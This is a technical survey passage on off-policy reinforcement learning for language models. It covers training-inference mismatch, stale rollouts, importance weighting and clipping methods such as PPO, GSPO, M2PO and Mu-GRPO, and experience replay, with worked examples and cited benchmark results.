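Even a rollout from the current weights can be off-policy. Training systems usually generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. The two perform the same calculation in different orders, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms. Just changing the number of requests in a batch can alter the result. Researchers call the difference between the two programs' results training-inference mismatch.

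*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the log-probabilities that the training and inference programs gave to one sentence from Qwen3-8B. Most agreed closely, but at one word the trainer gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break, which would have ended the clause. An average can hide large differences at individual tokens. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference in log-probability per batch was small, but the largest was close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

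The same study introduces VeXact, a generator whose log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, to test whether such differences do harm by themselves. In REINFORCE runs with one update per batch, Qwen3-30B-A3B began to deteriorate after step 280 when vLLM generated its rollouts, and its average validation reward fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.53. None of the rollouts were stale, so this is strong evidence that the software difference alone can destabilise a run.

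GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B failed in different ways depending on whether the trainer recomputed the old probabilities or used the ones the generator had recorded. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward dropped from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed almost to zero after step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, it declined to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the VeXact run held at around 0.93. Recorded probabilities give the right denominator for an importance weight, but the update still improves the trainer's version of the policy, which differs slightly from the one that generates text. In a check on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the one their advantage implied, compared with none under VeXact. During the first 700 steps with recomputed probabilities, the usual KL estimates stayed close to those of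 the healthy run, so the failure was not visible in them.

Li and colleagues measured how this source of error compares with staleness. For each token, they computed a third probability by running the generator's weights in the trainer's software. This let them split the log-ratio between trainer and generator exactly into a numerical discrepancy, caused by the software, and a policy lag, caused by the updates since the generator last received new weights. They trained small Qwen3 models for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic game, using a generator that either ran in low precision or kept its initial weights throughout.

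The low-precision generator's discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token, while the stale generator's lag grew by two orders of magnitude. Li and colleagues trace this growth to a feedback loop in which the lag biases an update, the biased update moves the weights further, and that movement enlarges the next lag. On-policy training raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%. Without correction, the low-precision runs reached 26.4% and the stale runs ended at 0.2%, below their starting accuracy. Subtracting the average gradient at each prefix restored the full 46.5% with the low-precision generator but reached only 12.2% with the stale one.

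The total gap over a response does not reliably predict the damage to training. Summed over long responses, the low-precision discrepancy came to 8.9, which would make a response's importance weight differ from 1 by a factor of several thousand, yet the corrected update showed no bias beyond ordinary sampling noise. The stale runs began to go wrong at about step 12, when their total gap reached a similar size. Policy lag does more harm because it comes from the trainer's own gradients, so it lines up with the next gradient instead of averaging out. But forty steps are too few to show that a software discrepancy stays harmless, and the worst failures in the VeXact comparisons appeared after hundreds of steps.

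Li and colleagues also found that the learning rate and the number of steps affected the lag only through their product. Runs with half the learning rate followed the same curve at half the speed. Two systems with a staleness of 64 updates can therefore have very different amounts of off-policy bias if their learning rates differ.

### Using one buffer to train and evaluate

Exact importance weights make an estimate unbiased only if the policy was chosen without looking at the data. This condition fails when the same buffer is used both to train a policy and to estimate how good it is. In *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022) call the resulting error reuse bias. It is the average difference between the trained policy's reward as estimated from the buffer and its actual reward.

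Suppose two responses are equally good and a noisy evaluator gives each a score of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The buffer holds one scored copy of each, and training selects whichever scored higher. There is a 75% chance that at least one scored 1, so the selected response's stored score is 0.75 on average, while fresh scores would average 0.5. The weights are exact and the evaluator hasn't changed, so the error comes entirely from using the same noisy scores both to select a response and to estimate its reward.

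Ying and colleagues prove that the bias is never negative if training finds the policy with the highest estimated reward on the buffer. It is positive after even one sufficiently small gradient step, unless every possible buffer would have given the same gradient. The bias also has no general upper limit, because for any fixed buffer size they construct an environment where the predicted reward is arbitrarily large and the true reward is arbitrarily close to zero. They add that collecting more trajectories can't eliminate the bias by itself. This claim has weaker support because it rests on an upper bound that doesn't shrink to zero, and the bias may be well below that bound.

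The experiments used small grid worlds and simulated robots, so the size of the effect in language-model training is still unknown. The same reasoning applies whenever a trainer draws the same rollout repeatedly or evaluates a checkpoint on the buffer that trained it. It doesn't apply to an old rollout that was never used for training, because that rollout didn't influence the current policy. Holding some rollouts out of training for evaluation removes this bias from the estimate, but the off-policy correction is still necessary.

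### Where stale rollouts do the most damage

These mechanisms suggest that old data should harm some updates far more than others. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) looked for the harmful updates by making rollouts extremely stale. They trained on each large set of rollouts for 1,024 updates before generating the next, and compared the results with training at a usual staleness of about four. With GRPO's normal limits on the importance weights, from 0.8 to 1.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned slowly and levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, it learned well at first and then collapsed. The old rollouts therefore still held useful information, but some of the updates they produced were destructive.

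Before the collapse, the average importance weight fell sharply on tokens with negative advantages. The trainer had kept making the same bad responses less likely long after π had stopped producing them. Tian and colleagues marked where a token's weight first dropped below a threshold, such as 0.0001, in each negative response, and tried removing different parts of the response from the update. Removing only the tokens below the threshold did not prevent the collapse. Removing the other tokens after that first point prevented it, as did removing the whole response.

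The prefix problem described earlier explains this. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.0001 and a later one has a weight of 0.9. If the other weights are close to 1, the correct weight for the later token is about 0.00009, because π would almost never reach that point in the response. GRPO applies 0.9, which is 10,000 times too large. The improbable token itself does little harm, since its small weight suppresses its update.

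Their method, Mu-GRPO, combines the wide limits with a rule that discards any negative response containing a token below the threshold. The average accuracies (%) over five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model | GRPO, staleness 4 | GRPO, staleness 1,024 | M2PO, staleness 1,024 | Mu-GRPO, staleness 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
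| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 |

Mu-GRPO recovered most or all of the performance lost to staleness on every model, and training took about a third less time on average. On a coding task, it scored 38.6% in less than half the time standard GRPO took to score 39.3%. It also remained effective when generation and training ran in parallel. But extreme staleness still reduced accuracy, which fell from 48.0% to 45.7% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B when one set of rollouts was used for all 4,096 updates.

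This is good evidence that the remedy works on other models, but weaker evidence that the diagnosis applies to them. The experiment that located the harmful tokens used one model, and the comparison across models changed the limits and the discarding rule together. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks, which makes small differences look more meaningful than they are and can hide a later decline. The clearest exception to the remedy's success is Qwen3-8B-Base, where Mu-GRPO scored two points below standard GRPO. M2PO, an earlier method that masks high-variance tokens instead of targeting negative responses, almost matched standard GRPO on that model.

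Other measurements support part of the diagnosis. In the VeXact comparison, recomputed probabilities distorted the loss more for tokens with negative advantages. When Li and colleagues corrected stale data only by subtracting the average gradient, the lag was also larger on these tokens, averaging −0.66 compared with −0.37 for tokens with positive advantages. When they used importance weights, the lag was the same for both groups. The difference between the groups therefore depends on the correction, so a rule that discards only negative responses may not suit every trainer.

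## Importance weights, truncation and clipping

In the two-response example, importance weights made the mix of stored responses exactly match what the current policy would produce. Real responses have hundreds or thousands of tokens, which makes the exact weight vary widely. Trainers therefore replace it with a less variable weight, but every such replacement brings back some of the bias.

### Deriving the weight

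The correct gradient is an average over π. Multiplying and dividing by μ(y | x) turns it into an average over μ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A\,\nabla\log\pi] = \sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w\,A\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

$$w = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} = \prod_t \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

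Here A is the advantage under the current policy, and ρ_t is the ratio for the token at position t.

Importance weighting requires μ to give some probability to every response that π might produce. Sampling settings can break this condition. For example, top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens at each step, so they have zero probability under μ, however likely π later makes them. If π puts 1% of its probability on such tokens at every prefix, 63% of its 100-token responses contain at least one, and reweighting the stored responses cannot account for them. The average weight would then be 0.37 instead of 1.

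The trainer also needs μ's log-probabilities. In *Rollout Correction*, Li explains that users of the verl library must turn on recording of these values during generation. The recorded values must also describe the distribution that produced the tokens, and Li and colleagues warn that this is not automatic with top-p sampling. For example, a generator might keep the top 90% of the probability at each step and rescale it to sum to one, but record the values from before the rescaling. Each recorded probability would then be 10% too low, and over 100 tokens the weight would be too large by a factor of about 38,000.

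An agent's rollout also contains text from tools. The probability of a tool's reply appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance weight, so it cancels, as Li shows in the verl derivation. This assumes that the tool still behaves as it did when the generator called it. If someone has since updated a search index, for example, the weight does not account for the change.

### Why the weight stays constant in differentiation

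In the derivation, w multiplies a gradient that has already been taken. Training software instead differentiates a loss, and the obvious loss is −w A log π. If the software differentiates w as well, the product rule gives

$$\nabla(w\log\pi) = w\,\nabla\log\pi + \log\pi\,\nabla w = (1+\log\pi)\,w\,\nabla\log\pi$$

because ∇w = w ∇log π. For a response with a probability of one half, the unwanted factor 1 + log π is 0.31, which accounts for the shrunken gradient in the earlier example. For any response with a probability below 0.37, the factor is negative. A 1,000-token response whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3 gets a factor of −299, so the update would push hard against good responses and towards bad ones.

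An instruction usually called stop-gradient or detach fixes this by making the software treat w as a constant. PPO does not need it because its loss uses the ratio directly, without log π, and differentiating w A gives the correct gradient, w A ∇log π.

### Why the exact weight is too noisy

Suppose that the squared ratio ρ_t² averages 1.005 at every prefix, which means that a typical ratio is about 7% away from 1. The squared weight of a 1,000-token response then averages

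$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[w^2] = 1.005^{1000} \approx 147$$

The effective sample size, as a fraction of the batch, is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 147, so the fraction is 1/147, or 0.7%. A batch of 1,024 stored responses is about as informative as seven equally weighted ones. With the same per-token ratios, the fraction would be 61% for 100-token responses, 8% for 500 tokens and 0.005% for 2,000.

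The log of the weight is a sum of many small terms, so its distribution is often approximately normal. If so, in the 1,000-token case, half the responses would have weights below 0.083, while about 8% would have weights above 2 and make up 79% of the total weight. A batch that happens to miss the largest weights gives a poor gradient estimate and a misleadingly high effective sample size.

Weighting each token separately delays the problem but does not remove it. Li and colleagues tracked the effective sample size of the token ratios in their Countdown runs with a stale generator. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell below 50% at step 11, when training with truncated token weights began to diverge from on-policy training. By step 30, the KL divergence between the two was 152 times that between two independent on-policy runs. The average log-ratio at step 11 was −0.15 per token, which would imply an effective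 sample size of 74% if the log-ratios were normally distributed. A few extreme tokens had lowered the effective sample size, so the average KL would have revealed the problem later.

### Weights for single tokens

The most common remedy weights each token by its own ratio ρ_t instead of the product. In the example, this reduces the average squared weight from 147 to 1.005. Trainers usually also cap the ratio, at a value between 1.5 and 5 in Li's guide. This remedy leaves the prefix error described earlier and an error in the advantage, which Hu and colleagues correct separately.

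A bound on the gap between the two kinds of weight comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*. Let D be the sum of |log ρ_t| over a response. The gradient with token weights differs from the one with the exact weight by at most

$$|A|\,(e^{D}-1)\sum_t \lVert\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\rVert$$

If |log ρ_t| averages 0.0001 over 1,000 tokens, D is 0.1 and the middle factor is 0.11. If it averages 0.01, D is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. The bound therefore guarantees a small error only when the two policies are almost identical, although the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

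The same paper proposes selective importance sampling, which accepts each token with probability ρ_t/M, where M is the largest ratio at that prefix. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep ρ_t. The paper claims that this adds no bias because accepted tokens follow π exactly, but the rejected tokens no longer follow μ, so ρ_t is the wrong weight for them. In the two-response example, M is 2.5. The method always accepts B, giving it a weight of 1 instead of 2.5, while A's average weight is 0.72 instead of 0.625. After weighting, the data is 74% A and 26% B, whereas π would produce equal numbers. Discarding the rejected tokens would have given the right mix. The reported improvements on mathematics and search tasks may still be real, but they probably come from pulling noisy weights towards 1.

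### Truncating and masking whole responses

Another option is to keep the weight for the whole response but limit its size. Truncation replaces w with min(w, C), where C is typically between 2 and 10. Masking drops any response whose weight exceeds C. The weights are unbiased only before truncation, although the verl documentation lists truncated weights as unbiased.

With the new scores and C = 2, the two-response example shows the bias:

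| Treatment | Weight of A | Weight of B | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 0.625 | 2.5 | −0.125 |
| Truncated at 2 | 0.625 | 2 | −0.075 |
| Masked above 2 | 0.625 | 0 | +0.125 |

Truncation preserves the sign of the estimate but shrinks it by 40%. Masking reverses the sign because it removes the better response, which has become more common under π. Both methods reduce the weight on responses the policy now produces more often, including those it has recently learned to produce.

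In the 1,000-token case with bell-shaped log-weights, truncating the weights at 2 raises the effective sample size from 0.7% to about 28%. The weights then add up to 36% of their correct total. Dividing them by their batch average, an option in verl, restores the total but not the correct relative weights of the responses. Masking responses with weights outside the range from 0.5 to 2 would discard 87% of the batch. Li recommends masking over truncation when the responses with extreme weights are likely to be garbage, which has to be judged from the data because the weights can't determine it.

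These limits treat long and short responses differently. In Li's example, a ratio of 1.1 at every token multiplies to 2.6 over 10 tokens and almost 13,800 over 100. A mask would keep the short response and drop the long one, although their per-token ratios are the same. Weights grow like this for responses that π has come to favour. For most long responses drawn from μ, the weights shrink towards zero because the log-ratios are negative on average.

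Length-normalised ratios avoid both extremes by using the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, w^(1/T) for a response of T tokens. In verl this mean serves only as a filter, typically with limits of 0.999 and 1.001. Those limits allow an exact weight between 0.90 and 1.11 for a 100-token response, but between 0.37 and 2.7 for a 1,000-token response. If the trainer then uses no further weights, it treats all responses that pass the filter as equally representative, which allows more off-policy bias in longer responses.

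### Clipping in PPO and GSPO

PPO limits how far an update can go instead of how much a response counts. For each token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where ε is usually 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the gradient disappears once ρ_t exceeds 1.2, so the token gets no further encouragement. If the advantage is negative, the gradient disappears once ρ_t falls below 0.8. All other tokens get the ordinary token weight. A token with a negative advantage and a very large ratio therefore keeps its full weight, which is why verl adds another limit of 3 for this case.

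Clipping leaves the same prefix error as other token weights and adds a bias against unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% before it reaches the limit, but a token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%. When the data are stale, many tokens are outside the clipping range before the first update, so the model never learns from them.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a 2025 variant of GRPO, applies one ratio to the entire response, so all tokens in it share the same weight and clipping decision. This length-normalised ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and its clipping range is much narrower than GRPO's. GSPO has low variance because the geometric mean stays close to 1 and barely reweights responses, but it can differ greatly from the exact importance weight. For example, a 1,000-token response with an exact weight of 0.083 has a GSPO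 ratio of 0.9975. If its advantage is positive, the response counts 12 times as much as it should.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, compared these methods in a small experiment with OLMo-2-0425-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K. At each of 80 steps, the model generated 256 responses. The trainer split them into 32 batches of eight and made one update on each, so the last batch was 31 updates old. It used every response once. Accuracies (%) at the end of training were:

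| Treatment of the stale responses | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Token weights without a limit | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| Token weights with PPO clipping | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| GSPO, range ±0.0003 | 52.3 | 53.1 |

A reference run that made a single update on all 256 responses reached 52.6%. Both clipped methods matched it, and the two unclipped methods fell 3.5 to 6.3 points short. The worst clipped run was three points better than the best unclipped one, so this difference probably isn't due to chance. Two seeds are too few to settle whether PPO clipping or GSPO is better, or whether unlimited weights are worse than none, as Hou suggests. The runs with unlimited weights and those with no weights differed by 0.1 points on one seed and 2.8 on the other.

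The experiment also can't show how much of the loss comes from off-policy bias. The reference run has only one seed and makes one update for every 32 in the other runs, at the same learning rate. Clipping may have helped simply by preventing the policy from moving too far. A control that made 32 updates on fresh batches of eight would separate these explanations. The responses were short, at about 110 to 140 tokens in Hou's standard run, so errors had few tokens over which to compound.

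### When the data are much older

Clipping does more harm as the training data gets staler. *BAPO* (2025) reports that on staler data GRPO clips more tokens, loses the diversity of its responses faster and trains less stably. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that GRPO without clipping at first learned better from data 256 updates old than GRPO with clipping, but then collapsed. In the study's analysis of 90 million training tokens, the ratios furthest from 1 tended to occur where the model was choosing between several plausible tokens, often at words such as "First", "Thus" or "verify" that begin a step of reasoning. This may be why clipping slowed learning.

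Their method, M2PO, replaces the limit on every token with a limit on the batch. It measures the average squared log-ratio,

$$\hat M_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log \rho_i)^2$$

over the N tokens that PPO could clip, namely those with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1 or a negative advantage and a ratio below 1. If the average exceeds 0.04, the trainer removes the token with the largest value and recomputes the average, repeating this until it is within the limit. The remaining tokens keep their full ratios. A limit of 0.04 corresponds to a typical log-ratio of 0.2, close to PPO's usual range, but a few tokens can go well beyond it if most stay near zero.

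Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling. Two tokens with log-ratios of +0.5 and −0.5 add nothing to the usual estimate of KL divergence but have an average square of 0.25. Zheng and colleagues prove that the limit also controls the variance of the token ratios. If all ratios lie between 1/R and R, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(\rho-1)^2] \le R^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(\log\rho)^2]$$

M2PO's constraint on token weights does not bound the weight of a whole response. If the squared token ratio averaged 1.04, the squared weight of a 1,000-token response would average about 10¹⁷. M2PO is therefore a stable way to use token weights, but it does not remove the prefix error.

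The tests used each rollout once, after a delay of 256 updates. Average accuracies (%) on eight mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | GSPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 51.3 |
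| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | not reported | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | not reported | 52.6 |

Stale data lowered GRPO's scores by 2.6 to 10.6 points, and M2PO recovered nearly all of that loss or more. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of tokens removed fell from 1.22% to 0.06%. Zheng and colleagues also tried GSPO, which did well in Hou's mild test, on four models with stale data. It clearly beat GRPO on only one of them and scored below GRPO on two.

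As in the Mu-GRPO comparison, the figures come from each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks. M2PO's lead over GRPO trained on fresh data doesn't show that old data are better, because the two runs differ in both the age of their data and their masking rule. But Tian and colleagues independently support the broader finding that stale rollouts remain useful if the trainer deals with the instability they cause.

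### Three policies instead of two

PPO's ratio has two jobs. It corrects for the policy that generated the data, and it limits how far the current update can go. With stale data these jobs conflict, because the ratio may exceed the limit before the update starts. Decoupled PPO, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman introduced in 2021, adds a third policy, the proximal policy π_prox. This is usually the trainer's policy just before it begins work on the batch. The objective for each token becomes

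$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\;\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 under μ and 0.15 under the proximal policy, and has a probability of 0.16 under the current policy. In ordinary PPO, the ratio is 0.16/0.10 = 1.6, which is above the clipping range, so the token contributes no gradient. In decoupled PPO, the clipped ratio is 0.16/0.15 = 1.07, which is within the range, and the front factor is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. The token's update is weighted by their product, 1.6, which is the correct token weight. The front factor can still become large, so trainers truncate or mask it. The method also requires an extra pass through the network to compute the proximal probabilities.

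A common mistake is to keep the new ratio but omit the factor in front, as though the proximal policy had generated the data. The token above would then get a weight of 1.07 instead of 1.6. Li and colleagues trained PPO this way with a stale generator, and accuracy on Countdown fell to zero. A method that clipped against the generator's weights reached 31.7%. That method also subtracted the average gradient at each prefix, so the choice of reference policy may not explain the whole difference.

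### When the old log-probabilities are missing

The earlier split of the log-ratio into a numerical discrepancy and a policy lag turns the ratio itself into a product of two factors. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, call the lag staleness and write the product as

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{\text{discrepancy}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

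where π_old has the weights that generated the token but runs in the training program. The two factors need different limits. A trainer should drop tokens where the discrepancy is large in either direction, while PPO's one-sided clip suits staleness better.

The generator doesn't produce π_old, and the old weights needed to compute it may be gone by the time a rollout reaches the trainer. Without π_old, the trainer can still compute the total ratio π/μ if the generator recorded its own log-probabilities, but it can't separate the numerical discrepancy (π_old/μ) from the staleness (π/π_old). For instance, a discrepancy of 1.3 and a staleness of 0.77 multiply to 1.00, so a token with a large numerical error looks on-policy.

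Some trainers replace π_old with a mixture of μ and π. Guan and colleagues prove that this adds no information. With a mixture of log-probabilities, the two factors become

$$\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)^{1-\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where α is the share given to μ. Both depend only on the total ratio, so limiting them separately just places a different limit on that ratio. The token with a total of 1.00 would pass for any α.

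They describe three ways to recover the exact values:

- save a snapshot of each version and reload it when its rollouts arrive;
- reserve some processors for a second model that computes old probabilities;
- interrupt generation before each change of weights and compute them for the unfinished responses.

An approximation that uses fewer computing resources keeps a moving average of recent weights as π_old. The average gives older weights less influence, so that its centre lies near the middle of the range of versions in use. It resets to the current weights when more than 10% of tokens fall outside the limits.

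Guan and colleagues tested these options on customer-service and delivery tasks, with rollouts at most three versions old. Average success rates (%) over five task sets were:

| Source of π_old | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| A later version that was still available | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| Mixture of μ and π | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Moving average | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| Exact, from snapshots | 44.2 | 47.8 |

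Exact values gave the best average for both models, and the moving average recovered at least about two thirds of the benefit. Snapshots took 40 GB of main memory for the smaller model and 76 GB for the larger, compared with 8 and 15 GB for the moving average. The second model saved 7% of the time with one division of the processors and added 7% with another. Saving the trainer's log-probabilities while the old weights are still loaded avoids these choices when the data is reused later. The generator and trainer were only three versions apart, so the results are a poor guide to a replay buffer, where a moving average could be far from the weights that generated a record.

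### Reweighting stored preference pairs

The same derivation applies to the pairs of responses used in DPO. If μ generated both responses independently, the exact weight of a pair is

$$w(y_1,y_2) = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\mu(y_1\mid x)\,\mu(y_2\mid x)}$$

The trainer multiplies the pair's loss by this weight and treats the weight as a constant. The variance problem is worse than for single responses. With two 1,000-token responses and the ratios assumed earlier, the squared weight averages 147², or about 21,500. There is often no usable μ, because the responses came from another model or from people.

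Weighted Preference Optimization, a method from 2024, avoids the denominator. It gives more weight to pairs whose responses are likely under the current policy, using probabilities normalised for length. This is easy to compute for any stored pair, but it ignores how often μ produced that pair. Suppose that a prompt has three responses, A, B and C. The old policy produced them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the current one produces them with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. Leaving out pairs of identical responses, and taking each response as a single choice so that length plays no part, the shares of the total weight (%) are:

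| Weight | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 22 | 11 |
| Current probabilities only | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Exact weight, truncated at 2 | 18 | 55 | 27 |
| Exact weight | 14 | 43 | 43 |

Using only the current probabilities moves the mix in the right direction but leaves too much weight on A and B, the pair that filled the old data. Truncated ratios come closer to the right mix here, if the generator's log-probabilities are available. As with rollouts, developers can record those log-probabilities when they sample the pairs, monitor the effective sample size and limit extreme weights. For pairs of unknown origin, the 2024 approach is still a practical approximation.

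Weights also have a more limited purpose in DPO than in a policy gradient. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy can fit every pair exactly, the same policy minimises the loss for any positive weights. A real model can't fit every pair, and training stops after a finite number of updates, so the weights determine which comparisons it learns best. The same reasoning applies to training a reward model with weights, and in neither case does reweighting correct old labels.

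### Missing responses and wrong scores

A weight can only change how much an existing record counts. Suppose that π has learned a new method of solving a problem and uses it 5% of the time, while μ used it once in 10,000 responses. Both probabilities are positive, so exact weights give an unbiased estimate, but it is correct only on average over many buffers. A single buffer of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no example of the method. If one does appear, its weight of 500 makes it dominate the batch. The trainer has to generate fresh responses to learn whether the method works.

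Importance weights also cannot correct a wrong score. They can enlarge its effect if π has come to favour the response that the old evaluator misjudged, as in the two-response example.

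## Limiting age, selecting records and changing the objective

Importance weights set how much a stored rollout counts once it is in the batch. A trainer can also limit the age of the rollouts that enter the batch, select the most useful ones, or change the training objective. These methods reduce off-policy bias without removing it, so many trainers combine them with clipping or token weights.

### Age limits and the share of fresh data

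The simplest control is a first-in, first-out buffer, but its capacity limits the age of rollouts only indirectly. A buffer for 10,000 rollouts covers ten training steps if each step adds 1,000. Trainers often leave out groups whose rollouts all have the same score, so if every rollout in half of the groups is later correct, each step adds only 500 and the buffer covers 20 steps. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* avoids this by removing every rollout after ten steps, however full the buffer is. In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a limit of ten steps worked best. Lower limits leave fewer rollouts to reuse, and higher limits keep staler ones.

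An age limit doesn't determine how much of a batch is stale. The same method keeps all the fresh rollouts and adds half as many stored ones, so two thirds of each batch is fresh. If it drew the batch evenly from the current step and the previous ten, only about 9% would be fresh. The best proportion of fresh rollouts may be lower than two thirds. *ExGRPO* (2025), which replays selected successes, worked best when stored rollouts made up half of the batch. When they made up three quarters, it performed worse than on-policy training.

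Asynchronous systems can limit how many versions the generator falls behind the trainer. In a run by Li and colleagues with a limit of four, the sampled tokens were 2.85 versions behind on average. One variant also checks the effective sample size of each response's token ratios and, if that size is below one half, regenerates the response with newer weights. Copying new weights to the generator took at most 1.5 seconds each time, in a run with about 4,500 seconds of training.

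Allowing more staleness in an asynchronous system saves little time once the generator and trainer are both busy. *LoongSage* (2026), a report on a production training framework, found that in a 100-step benchmark on 16 GPUs, asynchronous training was 1.34 times as fast as the baseline with the queue setting S at 1, and 1.35 times as fast with S at 2. Replay can save more because, as *ReFlow* argues, it reduces the number of new rollouts needed.

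### When replay saves computation

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* studies how much replay is worthwhile. Generators add rollouts to a first-in, first-out buffer, and trainers sample from it at random without removing the rollouts they draw. Let R be the number of new rollouts per update, B the batch size and N the buffer size. The oldest rollout is x = N/R updates old, and the average rollout is used y = B/R times. Because sampling is random, at an average of 1.8 uses about 17% of rollouts are never used and just over half are used at least twice.

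More reuse makes each update cheaper, but it also makes the data older and more repetitive. The technical summary *RL Experience Replay* (2026) sets out the paper's formula for this trade-off. Let c be the cost of generating a rollout divided by the cost of training on it. For a given c and a small learning rate, the computation needed to reach a given level of convergence is proportional to

$$\bar\sigma^2(x)\left(1+\frac{y}{c}\right)\left(\frac{1}{y}+\frac{1}{x}+\rho\right)$$

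The first factor is the gradient noise, which grows with age. The second is the cost of an update relative to the cost of generation, and the third measures how much of the noise remains after averaging over a batch. The constant ρ allows for correlation between rollouts, which makes them less informative than independent ones. For a fixed x, the best amount of reuse is

$$y^* = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\rho + 1/x}}$$

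Suppose, for illustration, that x = 10 and ρ = 0.15. If generation takes 80% of the computation without replay, c is 4 and the best average is four uses per rollout, which needs 36% less computation than using each rollout once. If generation takes half, c is 1, the best average is two uses, and the saving is 10%.

The formula treats staleness mainly as extra noise. The paper also allows for bias, which it assumes is at most κ times the distance the weights have moved. The proof requires xκη to be at most about 0.35, where η is the learning rate, so doubling the maximum age can require halving the learning rate. Above that limit, the formula doesn't cover the feedback loop described earlier.

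In experiments on the MATH dataset with Qwen2.5-7B, training with replay made slightly less progress per update but more per unit of computation. Larger buffers slowed learning but made it more stable, and sometimes raised the peak accuracy. Replay also improved the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts, by more than it improved single-attempt accuracy. Reserving part of the buffer for correct responses and replacing GRPO with a loss that has no importance ratios both looked promising as extensions.

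A well-chosen buffer reached the same accuracy with up to about 40% less computation. Summaries of the paper differ on whether this means all computation or generation alone. *RL Experience Replay* gives the figure for generation, which fits its example comparing a system with six generators and two trainers to one with five generators and three trainers. Measured in trainer time, total computation per update falls from 4 to 2.67, a third less, while generation falls from 3 to 1.67, or 44% less. If replay needed 8% more updates to reach the same accuracy, it would save 28% of total computation and 40% of generation.

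### Priorities that fade with age

Random sampling ignores how useful a rollout is. Prioritised experience replay, a method from earlier reinforcement learning, samples rollouts with larger learning signals more often. With language models, a priority assigned at collection can soon become misleading. FreshPER, the method introduced in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies it by a factor that shrinks with age:

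$$p = (|r|+\epsilon)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here r is the reward, ε is a small constant, Δ is the age in steps and τ is usually 500, so the priority halves every 347 steps. The sampling probability is proportional to p^0.6, which halves every 578 steps. If rewards are 0 or 1, FreshPER replays almost only successes, because failures have a priority close to zero.

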